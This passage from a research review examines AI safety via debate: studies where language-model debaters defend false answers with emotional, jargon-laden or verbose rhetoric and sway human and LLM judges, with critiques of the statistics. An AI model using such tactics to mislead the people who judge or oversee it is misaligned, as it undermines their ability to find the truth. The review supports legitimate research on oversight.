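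The trained debaters also quoted 96% more words from the stories, and a different judge, GPT-4o, ranked successive versions of the debater in almost the same order as the original judge. Models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent repeated themselves more and quoted less, though the fall in quotation was barely significant, and accuracy did not improve. Adjusting for the amount of quoted text as if it were only presentation would have removed part of what made the debaters useful.

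The experiment does not show that the judge became less sensitive to style. Both copies may have learned empty tactics that cancelled out, which would no longer happen if a polished model defended a false answer against a plainer opponent. The opponent's replies also did little to expose such tactics. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge's accuracy was 77% for debates and 75% when it read two sets of speeches whose writers had not seen each other's arguments.

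### Persuasive falsehoods at different lengths

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, gave the false side an advantage in style. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally, and a second defended a wrong answer with strong emotion and no sign of doubt. A third copy judged the two arguments, and neither side could rebut the other. They repeated this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using word limits from 30 to 300.

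They measured confident errors with the following rate:

$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{judge } i \text{ chose the false answer}]\; c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

The sum runs over verdicts, and c combines the judge's stated confidence with the probability it gave to its choice. For most models, the rate was lowest at limits of 90 to 120 words. At longer limits, it rose again for Mistral 7B and stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B, while two other models followed a mild U-shape. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers leave out necessary detail and very long ones overwhelm the judge with rhetoric.

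The results cannot show how much a longer answer helps the false side, because both answers had the same word limit. They also cannot separate the effect of emotional language from that of the claim itself, since only the false answers used such language. Because the error rate is weighted by the judge's confidence, it can fall even when the number of errors stays the same. A judge that is wrong 30 times in 100 has a rate of 30% if it is equally confident throughout, but only 19% if its confidence is 0.5 when wrong and 0.9 when right.

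### Manipulating each side in turn

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, avoided the imbalance by applying each manipulation sometimes to the true side and sometimes to the false one. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In every debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side had one turn to present the facts, one to argue and one to rebut. The judges read the debate but not the story.

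Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones (four manipulations, each applied to either side in two versions), for a total of 68 debates. In the manipulated debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's argument and rebuttal, leaving the opening statements and the opponent's speeches unchanged. After excluding 31 people, nearly all for reading implausibly fast, they had 369 judges. Each judged one debate and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit.

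They analysed the verdicts with a signed logistic regression:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{judge chooses side A}) = \alpha + \beta X$$

X is 1 if side A has the manipulation, −1 if side B has it and 0 if neither does. The intercept α captures the general preference for side A, which always spoke first, and β captures the pull towards the manipulated side. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, so a manipulation multiplied the odds of choosing the side that used it by about 1.44. Liu and colleagues converted this into a change in probability:

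$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\alpha + \beta) - \sigma(\alpha - \beta)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.693 - 0.520) \approx 0.086$$

The average shift towards the manipulated side is therefore 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The observed choices show where this figure comes from:

| Debates | Judges | Chose side A | Regression's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
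| Side A manipulated | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Side B manipulated | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

The regression assumes that a manipulation helps either side by the same amount in log-odds, but the observed effects were uneven. Compared with ordinary debates, manipulating side B lowered side A's share of judges' choices by 21 percentage points, while manipulating side A did not raise it. Only 72 judges saw ordinary debates, so side A's 70.8% share there could be several points too high by chance. The comparison between the two manipulated groups is more reliable and provides nearly all the evidence for the 8.6-point shift, but it does not show whether the manipulations help first and second speakers equally.

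None of the four manipulations had a statistically significant effect on its own:

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one fact from the opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as distorting the opponent's claim | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
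| Verbosity | Gave an additional reason, with supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The largest estimate, 11.1 points for verbosity, is the hardest to attribute to presentation because the verbosity condition changed content as well as length. A verbose debater might mention a broken latch as well as muddy footprints, and a sensible judge should give some weight to the second clue. The 11.1 points are therefore not an estimate of bias towards longer speeches. The jargon condition is a cleaner test of style because it kept the planned evidence the same.

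The debates were also unusually effective examples. Liu and colleagues first showed each manipulated debate to six LLM judges and kept it only if at least one switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on a language model, and ordinary jargon or repetition may have less effect. The selection is still relevant to training, because a debater rewarded by an LLM judge would also learn to repeat whatever persuaded that judge.

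Judges' overall accuracy was almost the same with and without manipulation, between 51% and 52%. This is expected when manipulation helps the true and false sides equally often, but it is also close to guessing. The 88 judges who identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%), but were no more accurate. They were asked to identify it after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

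Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They call this a substantial order effect, but each story had a fixed speaking order, with the correct side first in two stories and second in the other two. The gap is therefore not good evidence that people favour the first speaker, because the stories in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier.

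### What the design adds, and what remains untested

If debaters with weak evidence tend to use more jargon, jargon will be associated with losing in ordinary transcripts, and a regression might give it a negative coefficient even if it persuades judges. Controlling for the strength of the evidence would help only as far as the measure of it was accurate. Making two versions of the same debate, with jargon added to a different side in each, removes this association. Both sides' evidence and the speaking order are the same in the two versions, so they cancel out of the comparison without being measured. As with paired rendering, the rewriting must leave the content unchanged.

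The design can also show how much a tactic reduces accuracy when only the false side uses it. Suppose the true side would win 70% of debates without any manipulation, and the effect is the 0.366 that Liu and colleagues estimated. The true side would then win 77% of debates when only it used the tactic and 62% when only its opponent did. Average accuracy across the two cases would be 69%, so a researcher who looked only at the average would miss the 8-point loss when the false side uses the tactic.

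None of these seven studies uses regression to adjust debate verdicts for length or tone and then checks whether the adjusted verdicts are more accurate. Such a test would need judges to report a probability, as Khan and colleagues' human judges and Arnesen and colleagues' LLM judge did. Suppose a judge gives side A a 60% chance of being right, and side A's speech is one standard deviation longer than side B's. If the length coefficient is 0.5 log-odds per standard deviation, the adjustment lowers the log-odds from 0.41 to −0.09 and the probability to 48%, which reverses the verdict. Because the correct answers are known, researchers could count how many reversals fix a mistake and how many create one. They should estimate the coefficient from debates in which length varies but evidence does not, and count the reversals in a separate set of debates.
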